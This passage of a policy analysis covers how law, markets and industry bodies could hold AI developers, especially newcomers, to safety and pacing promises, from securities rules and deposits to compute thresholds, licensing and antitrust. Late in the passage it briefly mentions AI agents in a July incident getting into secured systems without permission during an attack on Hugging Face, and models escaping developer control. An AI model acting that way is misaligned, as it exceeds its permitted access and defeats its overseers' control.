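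The FTC has also lost much of its independence from the White House. The Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President may remove its commissioners (*Wiley Consumer Protection Download*, 2026). Lina Khan, who chaired the agency under President Biden, doubts that it will seriously investigate executives who have private lunches with the President. She calls the Accord "laughably toothless" but thinks existing laws on deception, hacking and defective products already apply to AI companies (WBOI, *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*, 2026). Khan is a political opponent of the current leadership, but a developer relying on the FTC to hold its rivals to their promises would still have to predict what future presidents will want.

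State attorneys general can act without waiting for the FTC. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October for alleged violations of consumer-protection law, Engadget reports.

### Statements to investors

A safety promise can also mislead people who buy a company's shares. Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, lets investors sue if they relied on a false or misleading statement that mattered and lost money because of it. They must prove that the company knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that the statement was misleading. Buyers who sue over the registration document for a new share offering, such as Anthropic's S-1, generally don't have to prove what the company knew. The SEC can bring its own case without showing that any investor lost money.

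A company's statements about safety can be specific enough to lead to charges of misleading investors. In 2022, Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and its former chief executive $1 million to settle SEC charges that they had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after a fatal crash. Neither admitted the charges. Courts often dismiss cases over vaguer statements, such as a claim that safety is a company's top priority, because they do not expect investors to rely on them.

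Investors have little reason to sue over a breach that makes them richer. If a developer secretly breaks a promise to pace its development and then launches the best model on the market, its shares will probably rise. The breach would hurt shareholders only if it led to a scandal, a penalty or a disaster. Private lawsuits are therefore a poor way to stop the kind of cheating that rivals fear most. The SEC could still act, but it would have to decide that a profitable breach was worth pursuing.

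These rules also cover private companies that sell shares. In 2018, the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing start-up, with deceiving its investors. A newcomer that uses a safety promise to raise money therefore takes on some legal risk from the start. It can reduce that risk, without other developers finding out, by privately telling its few large investors that the promise may change.

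### Charters and boards

A company can write a public purpose into its charter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Their directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. In Delaware, where both are registered, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, not other people whom a dangerous model puts at risk. The shareholders generally need to hold 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed.

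Directors of any Delaware company must also make a good-faith effort to oversee its most serious risks. In 2019, the state's supreme court allowed a shareholder's lawsuit to proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker behind a deadly listeria outbreak. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for hearing about food safety. The Accord could make such cases easier to bring against directors of AI companies because, under it, a board committee would receive the auditors' reports. Directors who ignored a warning in those reports could not claim that they were never told. But these lawsuits are meant to compensate the company for harm that its directors allowed, so they too are of little use against a breach that is profitable for the company.

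Directors' fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders can also discourage restraint. Holland & Knight lists these duties among the legal risks of taking part in its analysis of agreements to slow AI development. A shareholder could complain that the board gave up profits for nothing. But courts rarely overrule directors who made an informed decision in good faith, and a public benefit corporation has more freedom to put safety first.

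A company can also change its charter. Elon Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and gave up that status by May 2024. A start-up whose founders control the votes could do the same whenever its public benefit purpose became inconvenient.

A promise to a public official may be harder to escape. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made commitments about its governance to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. One was that the directors of its business would consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The two officials had this influence because a charity controlled OpenAI, and attorneys general supervise charities. They don't have the same influence over a newcomer that starts as an ordinary company.

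### Two industries that policed themselves

Members of an industry body can agree to punish one another without going to court. At the end of the 1980s, the US chemical industry's main trade association started a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members had to accept codes on matters such as preventing pollution and accidents. In the early years, companies assessed their own progress. The association could in principle expel a member, but had no explicit scale of penalties.

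Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 and adjusted for the size and type of each plant. They found no evidence that members improved faster than other companies, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. More polluting companies were also more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that a programme without explicit sanctions attracts companies that want the reputation of membership without improving their performance.

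Later evidence is more mixed. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated in 2013 that joining the programme raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside it. But in another study that year, they estimated that joining cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69%. One plausible explanation is that an accident damages the company's own plant, whereas its neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. If so, a programme without penalties can help companies do what is already in their interest.

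The American nuclear industry gave its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), much more power. The utilities founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, inspect and score each plant about every two years. The chief executives learn one another's scores at a private meeting. A bad score can also raise a plant's premiums at the industry's mutual insurer, which requires its members to belong to INPO.

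INPO has used this influence against senior managers. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the utility's board that management was to blame, and the company's two top executives soon left. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees treats the case as a sign of INPO's strength, but he also stresses that INPO depends on the backing of a regulator that can close a plant.

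American reactors did become more reliable. They produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO's contribution is hard to measure because every operator belonged to it, leaving no comparison group like the one in King and Lenox's study, and because the government tightened its own rules in the same period.

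Sanctions are probably not the only reason the two programmes turned out differently. The utilities mostly served separate regions, so they lost little by showing one another their mistakes. Each also knew that an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers share that concern, but they compete for the same customers and guard their methods.

A newcomer to nuclear power also has little choice about joining, because it cannot run a reactor without a licence and insurance. An AI start-up can train a model without joining any industry body. The AI industry already has one, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. An expelled company would lose some contacts and standing but could keep training models. Expulsion would matter far more if insurers, investors or cloud providers dealt only with members, although an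 arrangement that shut out start-ups would raise antitrust questions.

### Deposits that a newcomer could lose

A company without a reputation could instead put money at risk. It would hand a deposit, or bond, to a neutral party and lose the money if an arbitrator found that the company had broken its promise. The economist Oliver Williamson described such arrangements in 1983 as giving a "hostage".

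It is unclear whether anyone has worked out a scheme of this kind for AI developers' safety promises. In a related proposal, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance and pay extra damages when an accident shows that they risked a much larger one. His proposal would rely on courts and legislation rather than a voluntary deposit.

The earlier calculation for unequal developers can show how large a deposit would need to be. As before, the industry's prize is 1 in every period, s is a developer's share under the agreement, g is the share it could seize by cheating, and the others notice after k periods. The cheat then earns nothing more and loses a deposit of D. If the deposit pays its owner a normal return in the meantime, the promise holds when:

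D ≥ (g(1 − δ^k) − s) / ((1 − δ)δ^k)

The table assumes a prize of $10 billion per period, δ = 0.9 and a newcomer with 5% of the market (s = 0.05).

| Detection time | Newcomer level with the leaders (g = 1) | Newcomer slightly behind (g = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | $5.6 billion | None needed |
| 2 periods | $17 billion | None needed |
| 4 periods | $45 billion | $5.5 billion |
| 6 periods | $79 billion | $13 billion |

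This newcomer would earn $0.5 billion per period under the agreement, so a $17 billion deposit is about 35 periods of income. The same money would buy more than half a million H100 chips at $30,000 each. A start-up with that much money would want to spend it on training. Established rivals would also have a reason to demand a deposit that no start-up could afford.

If the deposit is smaller than the gain from cheating, a developer can break its promise, forfeit the deposit and still profit. The other parties may even be worse off than with no deposit, because they may relax their monitoring when they see so much money at stake. The gain may also continue after the cheating is detected, since the developer still has its model. If it permanently keeps a tenth of the prize, each deposit needed in the first column rises by $10 billion. A developer that expects its next model to win it a lasting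 monopoly would probably forfeit any sum that it and its backers could raise.

Someone also has to decide when a developer has forfeited the money. The leaders would gain by accusing a newcomer, so they should not be the judges. Even a neutral arbitrator will make mistakes. If an honest newcomer has a 5% chance of wrongly losing $17 billion, signing costs it $850 million on average, so it may well refuse to sign.

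The money must also be there when it is due. American coal companies must guarantee that they will restore the land they mine, and regulators let some large ones back this guarantee with their own financial strength instead of setting money aside. Three of the largest, Alpha, Arch and Peabody, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion of these self-backed guarantees outstanding. An AI start-up's own shares would be similarly poor security, because they could be worthless if the company failed and very valuable if it broke the agreement and succeeded.

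Deposits look most practical while a newcomer is still behind and would gain little by cheating. The required deposit would have to rise as the company approached the frontier. The company would need to agree to the increases at the start, and its investors would need to set the money aside, because the company would have good reason to refuse a large payment by the time it fell due.

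## Binding developers who never signed

A law can bind a newcomer even if it declines to post a deposit, sign a contract or join an industry body. If a statute places duties on anyone who trains a frontier model, each new company owes those duties as soon as it qualifies, so the leading developers no longer need promises from companies that do not exist yet. This helps only if the statute requires more than paperwork and applies to a newcomer before its model becomes dangerous.

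### The four existing laws

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws of this kind. The three state laws all require safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Illinois's SB 315 was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, but by mid-September *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) listed Illinois with California and New York as a state with a frontier safety law.

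| Law | Who it covers | What they must do | From when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. They count as "large" if revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year | All: a transparency report at release, and incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent. Large: also publish and follow a safety framework | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
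| New York RAISE Act | The same two groups | Much as in California, but incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar definitions | Frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports | Start date not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| EU AI Act | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^25: notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

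California's SB 53 requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The law does not set a level of safety that models must meet. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to satisfy SB 53 but also kept its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. He takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and have another "for real".

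The European law is stricter because it requires developers above its threshold to test their models and reduce the risks, and it lets the Commission order a company to withdraw a model. The four laws can turn a newcomer's promises to report or test into duties, but none of them limits how fast a developer may advance.

### One newcomer under all four laws

Suppose a start-up has $20 million in annual revenue and plenty of investor money. It finishes a training run slightly above 10^26 FLOP in February 2027 and releases the model worldwide in April.

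In California, the start-up is a frontier developer but not a large one. It has to publish a high-level transparency report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It does not need a safety framework or an assessment of whether the model could cause a catastrophe. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the statute directs that penalty at large developers. The state therefore has little power to enforce the start-up's few duties.

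New York treats the start-up much the same way, except that it has only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois also treats the start-up similarly, to the extent that its definitions match those of the other two states.

The EU AI Act applies to the start-up regardless of its revenue. Its training run is ten times the European threshold, and it has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross that threshold, which may be before training ends. It then has to meet the full set of duties. Three per cent of its revenue is only $600,000, so the maximum fine is €15 million, which is most of its income for a year. But the start-up can avoid all of this by not offering the model in Europe, in which case it would have no legal duty anywhere to have a safety plan, even though its model is near the frontier.

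If the model sells well, the start-up's revenue might pass $500 million by the end of 2027. The start-up would then become a large developer under California law in January 2028, nine months after the release, and could train a successor in the meantime. A revenue test therefore exempts a newcomer for much of the period when its promises are least trustworthy.

Safe Superintelligence is an even clearer case because it said at its founding that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. It could in principle train the most powerful model in the world before earning any revenue. By contrast, a new laboratory inside a large company such as Microsoft would be a large developer from its first training run above the compute threshold, because SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates (companies under common control).

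California's legislators added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. They later raised it to $500 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025). They also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. The concern for small firms is reasonable, but having few customers doesn't make a developer's model safer. Lawmakers could reduce the paperwork for small developers while keeping the duties to test and secure the model. Magic and Cohere have both published safety policies, so small companies can produce a safety framework.

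### What should trigger the rule

A law can identify frontier developers by training compute, revenue, research spending or the measured capability of their models. The choice matters most for newcomers, since any of these tests would cover OpenAI or Google.

| Trigger | Well-funded start-up without sales | Large company entering late | Developer improving an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Covered | Depends on whether the original training counts |
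| Revenue above $500 million | Not covered | Covered at once | Usually not covered |
| Research spending above $1 billion a year | Covered once it spends that much | Covered | Usually not covered |
| Measured capability | Covered if someone tests the model | Covered if someone tests the model | Covered if someone tests the model |

A compute threshold lets a developer know before training starts whether the rule will apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that compute is nevertheless the wrong target. Modern AI systems combine several models with other software, and their abilities depend partly on how much computing power they use when running. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will also cover many models that are far from the frontier. Amendments to California's SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024,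 added a minimum training cost of $100 million to prevent this.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead, for example those that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way, because their products change too quickly for rules about each one. Company-wide rules could also cover dangers that do not come from any single model, such as the theft of research secrets or sabotage by an employee.

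Research spending is a better test than revenue for a start-up funded by investors. It also counts experiments that never become a product. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, most of it on experiments rather than the final training of released models. But a spending test misses a developer that catches up cheaply by distilling a stronger model or improving an open one. Such a developer might never spend $1 billion on research, and it may be the newcomer with the least money for safeguards.

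A capability test would cover that developer because it measures only what the model can do. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified capability level. But someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rule applies, and a developer that wants to stay below the threshold has an incentive to test badly. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the same group argue that scientists and regulators cannot reliably determine a model's future dangers, so judging models case by case is bound to fail (Common Dreams).

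The tests work better together. A low compute or spending threshold could require a developer to register and submit to outside testing, and the results could then decide whether heavier duties apply. Most companies above the threshold would have to do little more than file a report and help the testers. Developers that distil or build on other models could still escape these requirements unless the law also counted the compute used to train the original model. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would partly address this by counting both the original training run and later substantial changes, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

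### How fast a compute threshold erodes

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, the compute needed after t years for what once took 10^26 FLOP is:

10^26 / r^t

The table applies this to three rates. The last column uses an assumed H100 rental price of $2 an hour. At that price, the 70 million chip-hours of a 10^26 FLOP run cost about $140 million.

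| Efficiency gain per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Rental cost after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $24 million |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $5 million |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $0.6 million |

President Biden's order set a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute in October 2023, when no publicly known model had reached it. California and New York adopted the same threshold, as did the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. If training efficiency tripled each year, by October 2026 a company could have matched a 10^26 model built with 2023 methods while using less than 4% of the threshold compute.

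The rate is very uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of 2.8 times a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from five to 14 months, or from 5.3 down to 1.8 times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the past gain came from a few changes that help most at large scale, and that small models had improved far more slowly. If so, a developer with a small budget benefits less than the table implies.

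Other evidence suggests that past rates are too low. They describe pre-training and leave out most of the gains from reinforcement learning and distillation. AI systems also now do some of the research, and METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to them. A sixfold gain is above the range Ho and colleagues found, but it is not implausible for the next few years.

The erosion of a fixed threshold matters more for some dangers than for others. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon stays dangerous after newer models overtake it, and the threshold will miss more and more such models. If the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, a newcomer at the frontier in 2029 will probably still need a very large training run, so the threshold will cover it. The same threshold can therefore be too high to catch models that could help build biological weapons,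 while still covering many models that are too far behind the frontier to pose the second danger.

Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year, but a threshold of 3.7 × 10^24 would apply to runs that cost about $5 million, which many start-ups and some universities could afford. They could also let an official adjust it, a power the European Commission has. California's legislators struck out a similar power for the state's attorney general, so a state department can only recommend changes and the legislature has to pass them. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that regulators would find the right number even if they could change it.

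### Licensing before training

A licence would apply earlier than the state laws, which mostly apply once a model exists. A developer planning a training run above the threshold would first have to show a regulator how it intends to secure the weights, monitor the model and test it during training. The regulator could approve the plan, add conditions or refuse. It could also require further approval before the developer uses the model internally or releases it.

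Requiring permission addresses the commitment problem more directly than a duty to report. Nobody has to predict whether the newcomer will keep its word once it has a leading model, because it cannot lawfully build one without permission. The decision also comes before the company has spent the money, when it has the least to lose by waiting. Investors would probably refuse to fund a $140 million training run that might be illegal.

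No frontier developer needs such a licence today, but several American politicians have proposed something similar. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In May 2026, the Trump administration was considering government clearance for some frontier models before release, which its chief economic adviser compared to the approval of new drugs (National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*). Both proposals would apply after a model is trained but before it is released.

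Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed licensing AI companies instead of training runs. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter approved by Congress, and smaller ones would need one from a new federal authority. New entrants would therefore need a charter whatever their size. Charters would have to be renewed every ten years. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and high-risk systems would need separate approval before release. But the framework does not define an "AI company", so it could apply to thousands of firms that never train a large model.

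A licensing office would need enough skilled reviewers to keep up with applications. Suppose each review takes 60 days and the office can handle five at once, so it completes about 30 a year. If twelve developers each apply four times a year, they submit 48 applications, and the backlog grows by 18 every year. Safe models would soon be left waiting, or the office would be under pressure to approve plans without reading them properly.

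Funding may be easier to find than qualified evaluators. A draft federal bill of June 2026 would have given CAISI, the federal testing centre, $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). At the $500,000 per evaluator assumed earlier, $100 million a year would pay for 200 evaluators if the centre spent the money on nothing else. But the centre would be recruiting from the same small group of experts as METR and the developers.

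Licensing also gives officials a great deal of power, and they can misuse it or make mistakes. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei's plan relies on a regulator whose own conduct nobody knows how to guarantee. A right of appeal and fixed deadlines for decisions would reduce this danger, but they would make it harder to stop a reckless developer quickly.

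### Control through suppliers

A licensing requirement does little if a company can train a model without a licence and nobody notices. Suppliers could enforce the requirement. A cloud company would check who controls any customer that orders thousands of chips, confirm that the customer has a licence or meets the safety rules, and suspend service if the regulator told it to. Chip sellers would make the same checks before large sales.

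Enforcing the rules through cloud providers works even on a newcomer that ignores the law, because newcomers tend to rent their chips. Suspending an account stops a training run within hours, while a lawsuit may take years. There are also far fewer large providers than potential developers, so the regulator has fewer companies to supervise.

SB 1047 would have placed duties on compute providers as well as developers, including checks on customers that rented enough computing power to train a covered model. Its successor SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. A 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress, which did not pass, would have put frontier models, advanced chips and cloud services under a single safety review office.

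American export controls already make suppliers check their customers. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries, and Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Neither measure concerns the safety of a customer's models, but an agency that can ask where a chip is could also ask whether the company using it has a licence.

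Supplier checks miss developers that already own their chips, and threshold erosion also weakens the checks. The example run needs 29,000 chips for 100 days. After three years of threefold annual efficiency gains, an equally capable model would need about 1,100 chips, or about 130 if the annual gains were sixfold. A customer renting 130 chips looks like thousands of others, so the provider would have no reason to investigate.

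Cloud companies that build competing models could also use a safety rule as an excuse to turn a rival away, or overlook violations by a start-up they have invested in. The regulator, not the cloud company, should therefore decide who qualifies. Jayapal's framework would remove this conflict of interest by letting a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both.

### Amodei's five principles

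In June 2026, Amodei wrote that transparency laws and controls on chip exports were "not enough". His essay of 30 November proposed that federal legislation contain at least five elements:

1. Risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally.
2. Independent testing and audits, with government authority to block unsafe models.
3. Embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, possibly in the form of a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop more advanced ones.
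5. Pacing of the frontier, through safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances its models further.

The first two elements go beyond the state laws, which neither require an assessment before training nor let an official block a model. The fifth would be the first legal limit on capability. Like the ceiling Pachocki proposed, it would leave newcomers free to catch up.

Amodei compares the wait in the fourth element to a control rod in a reactor. The wait slows a company most when its progress is fastest. Suppose AI becomes so good at research that a new model can build its successor in 60 days. Without a wait, a company could produce about six generations a year. A 90-day wait would stretch each cycle to 150 days and cut the number to between two and three. If a generation takes 180 days to build, the same wait reduces the number only from two to about 1.4. Even if building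 a model took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only four generations a year, compared with 26 under the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted.

The calculation assumes that each model does most of the work of developing the next. During the wait, a company could keep working with its older models, and each new generation might bring a larger improvement. A qualified agency could extend the wait, but it would need to understand the new model well enough to know when it should.

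Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* describes the rule as covering the use of a frontier model to improve future frontier models. But a newcomer may do its research with a model bought from a leader. If the wait applied only to the model's developer, a customer could use a newly released model to catch up while the developer was still waiting. The law would have to cover such customers, or require developers to forbid this use in their terms of service.

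Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which brings back the problem of the newcomer with little revenue. His other proposals reduce it slightly. States could still pass stricter laws, which could cover developers that the federal law exempted. A developer would also remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if it complied with every regulation. But a start-up with $20 million in revenue could not pay for $1 billion in damage, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it less than it would deter a large company.

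Mowshowitz supports the principles but cannot see how to specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. Westover and Sheffield fear that companies would act as dangerously as before, but with official approval. The power to block models would answer part of this criticism if officials were willing to use it against a company whose model had passed its tests.

### The federal bills in December 2026

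No federal law on frontier AI had passed by 4 December. The table shows the main proposals and whether each would cover the start-up with $20 million in revenue and a training run just above 10^26 FLOP.

| Proposal | Main provisions | Would it cover the start-up? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Reports from all frontier developers; frameworks and audits for larger ones; emergency orders | Yes, but only for reports and emergency orders | Introduced 23 July, under revision |
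| SAFE AI Act | Frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties, emergency powers | Not yet specified | Outline, 19 November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to shut systems down; government may order it | No | Introduced 23 July |
| Anthropic's draft | Testing, published plans, outside evaluators | Only if it spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | Private draft |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Government testing before sale | Yes | Introduced in 2025 |
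| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI until rules exist | Yes, if its model counts as advanced | Introduced in September |
| National AI Charter Act | Federal charter for every AI company | Yes | Framework only |

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of the broad bills. Its higher tiers depend on AI development spending over the past 36 months, including spending by affiliates, so the start-up could reach them before it had any sales. According to PolicyRisk, it would then have 90 days to publish a framework and begin annual audits. That delay leaves another gap, though a much shorter one than California's revenue test does.

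The bill also lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a frontier developer's work on a model, including its internal use, if there is "an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)). This addresses an objection in *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, which pointed out that under the earlier June draft a developer could fail its audit, pay a penalty and release the model anyway. An emergency order could stop the release, but only if officials recognised the danger in time.

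The AI Kill Switch Act has larger penalties, up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, but its coverage is narrower. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Act applies only if training the system costs more than $100 million at American cloud prices and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The start-up's run would meet the cost test at any rental price above about $1.45 per chip-hour, but the start-up would fail the earnings test. Read literally, the earnings test would also exclude a leading company's new system, because it would have no earnings from the previous year.

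Lawmakers introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not apply if the same kind of attack happened again. The bill covers systems offered to others and incidents outside structured testing. The July attack began inside a test and mostly involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek the block, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Amodei's second principle, which he published less than a month after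 that account appeared, seems to call for a broader power.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines superintelligence partly by abilities such as speeding up AI research and getting into secured systems without permission. OpenAI's agents did the latter in July, so the bill might ban existing models, depending on how it combines its criteria.

The sharpest dispute is over whether a federal law would preempt, or override, state laws. In June, OpenAI proposed writing the state laws into federal law and barring the states from adding to them (Institute for Security and Technology, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026)). The FRONTIER Act as introduced would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas. On 19 November, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published a revised outline that would override only weaker state laws. The SAFE AI Act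 would likewise be "a floor – not a ceiling", according to Rep. Sara Jacobs's office (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

Preemption would make an outdated trigger harder to fix. If a federal law set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations and barred states from going lower, only Congress could lower it as newcomers learned to do more with less compute. But developers would have one set of rules instead of several, which matters most to a start-up without a legal department.

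Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January has to start again. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. That falls short of the 60 votes most bills need to advance in the Senate and the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House's legislative framework of March 2026 opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI. A bill to create a licensing authority therefore looks less likely to become law than one to expand the existing testing centre.

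## Safety agreement or cartel

Without a federal law, frontier developers that want to coordinate the pace of their work would need an agreement among themselves, which may be illegal. Antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from agreeing not to compete, and a joint promise to improve products more slowly comes close to that. Such a promise could protect the public from a dangerous model, but it could also protect the companies from having to compete with a better one.

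### How restraint can be profitable

Suppose four developers each spend $10 billion a year on new models, mainly to avoid falling behind one another. If all four halve that spending, none loses ground to the others and each saves $5 billion. Customers wait longer for better models and may pay more for the existing ones. The companies would gain even if their models posed no danger, so their willingness to sign such an agreement is weak evidence that the public needs it.

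In the 1950s, American carmakers began joint research on cleaner exhausts and agreed to share patents. In 1969 the Justice Department sued them, alleging that they had used the programme to delay pollution controls, partly by agreeing not to install them before a common date. The carmakers settled without admitting the charge.

No single test separates a safety agreement from a cartel, but several features help:

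- **The trigger.** A limit on models that can break into secured systems is tied to a danger. A limit on the number of releases a year is not.
- **The savings.** Members that move staff and computing power from capabilities to safety give up much of the profit from slowing down.
- **Outsiders.** In a safety agreement, a company that meets the same standard can compete on the same terms as the members.
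- **The judge.** Someone with no stake in the outcome decides who has met the standard.

### What American antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. The section covers agreements, not decisions that a company makes alone. Anthropic could therefore decide alone to postpone a training run without breaking this law. But an agreement need not be in writing, and a court can infer one from how companies behave.

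Some agreements are illegal in themselves, or "per se". They include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers, rig bids, and cut output simply to reduce competition. The plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement exists, and the court won't consider the reasons for it.

Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can reply that it also helps competition, for example by making a new product possible, and the plaintiff can then argue that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a cut in output, and that the choice between the two rules would decide the case. It thinks a court would treat companies much more favorably if they invested jointly in safety research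 but set their own development timetables.

Companies that lose an antitrust suit can owe private plaintiffs three times the plaintiffs' losses, and each company is liable for the whole sum. Courts also refuse to enforce agreements that violate antitrust law, so a developer that slowed down under one would have no claim against a rival that secretly kept going.

### Why safety is a weak defence

An engineering society once barred its members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider whether that was true. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a defendant cannot argue in court that "competition itself is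 unreasonable" and would have to take that argument to Congress.

The case for pacing similarly holds that competition makes developers careless. A court that followed the 1978 decision might accept every fact in Amodei's essay and still rule against the companies.

The decision does leave some room for safety agreements. The Court said that a profession's ethical rules may promote competition, and in 1999 it required a closer look at advertising limits that a dentists' association had defended as protection against misleading claims. This reasoning could help justify common tests for AI models, because customers cannot easily judge a model's safety themselves. A joint slowdown is harder to defend this way because many of the people it protects, such as potential victims of a cyberattack, are not the developers' customers, and American antitrust law mostly leaves harm to such people to legislatures.

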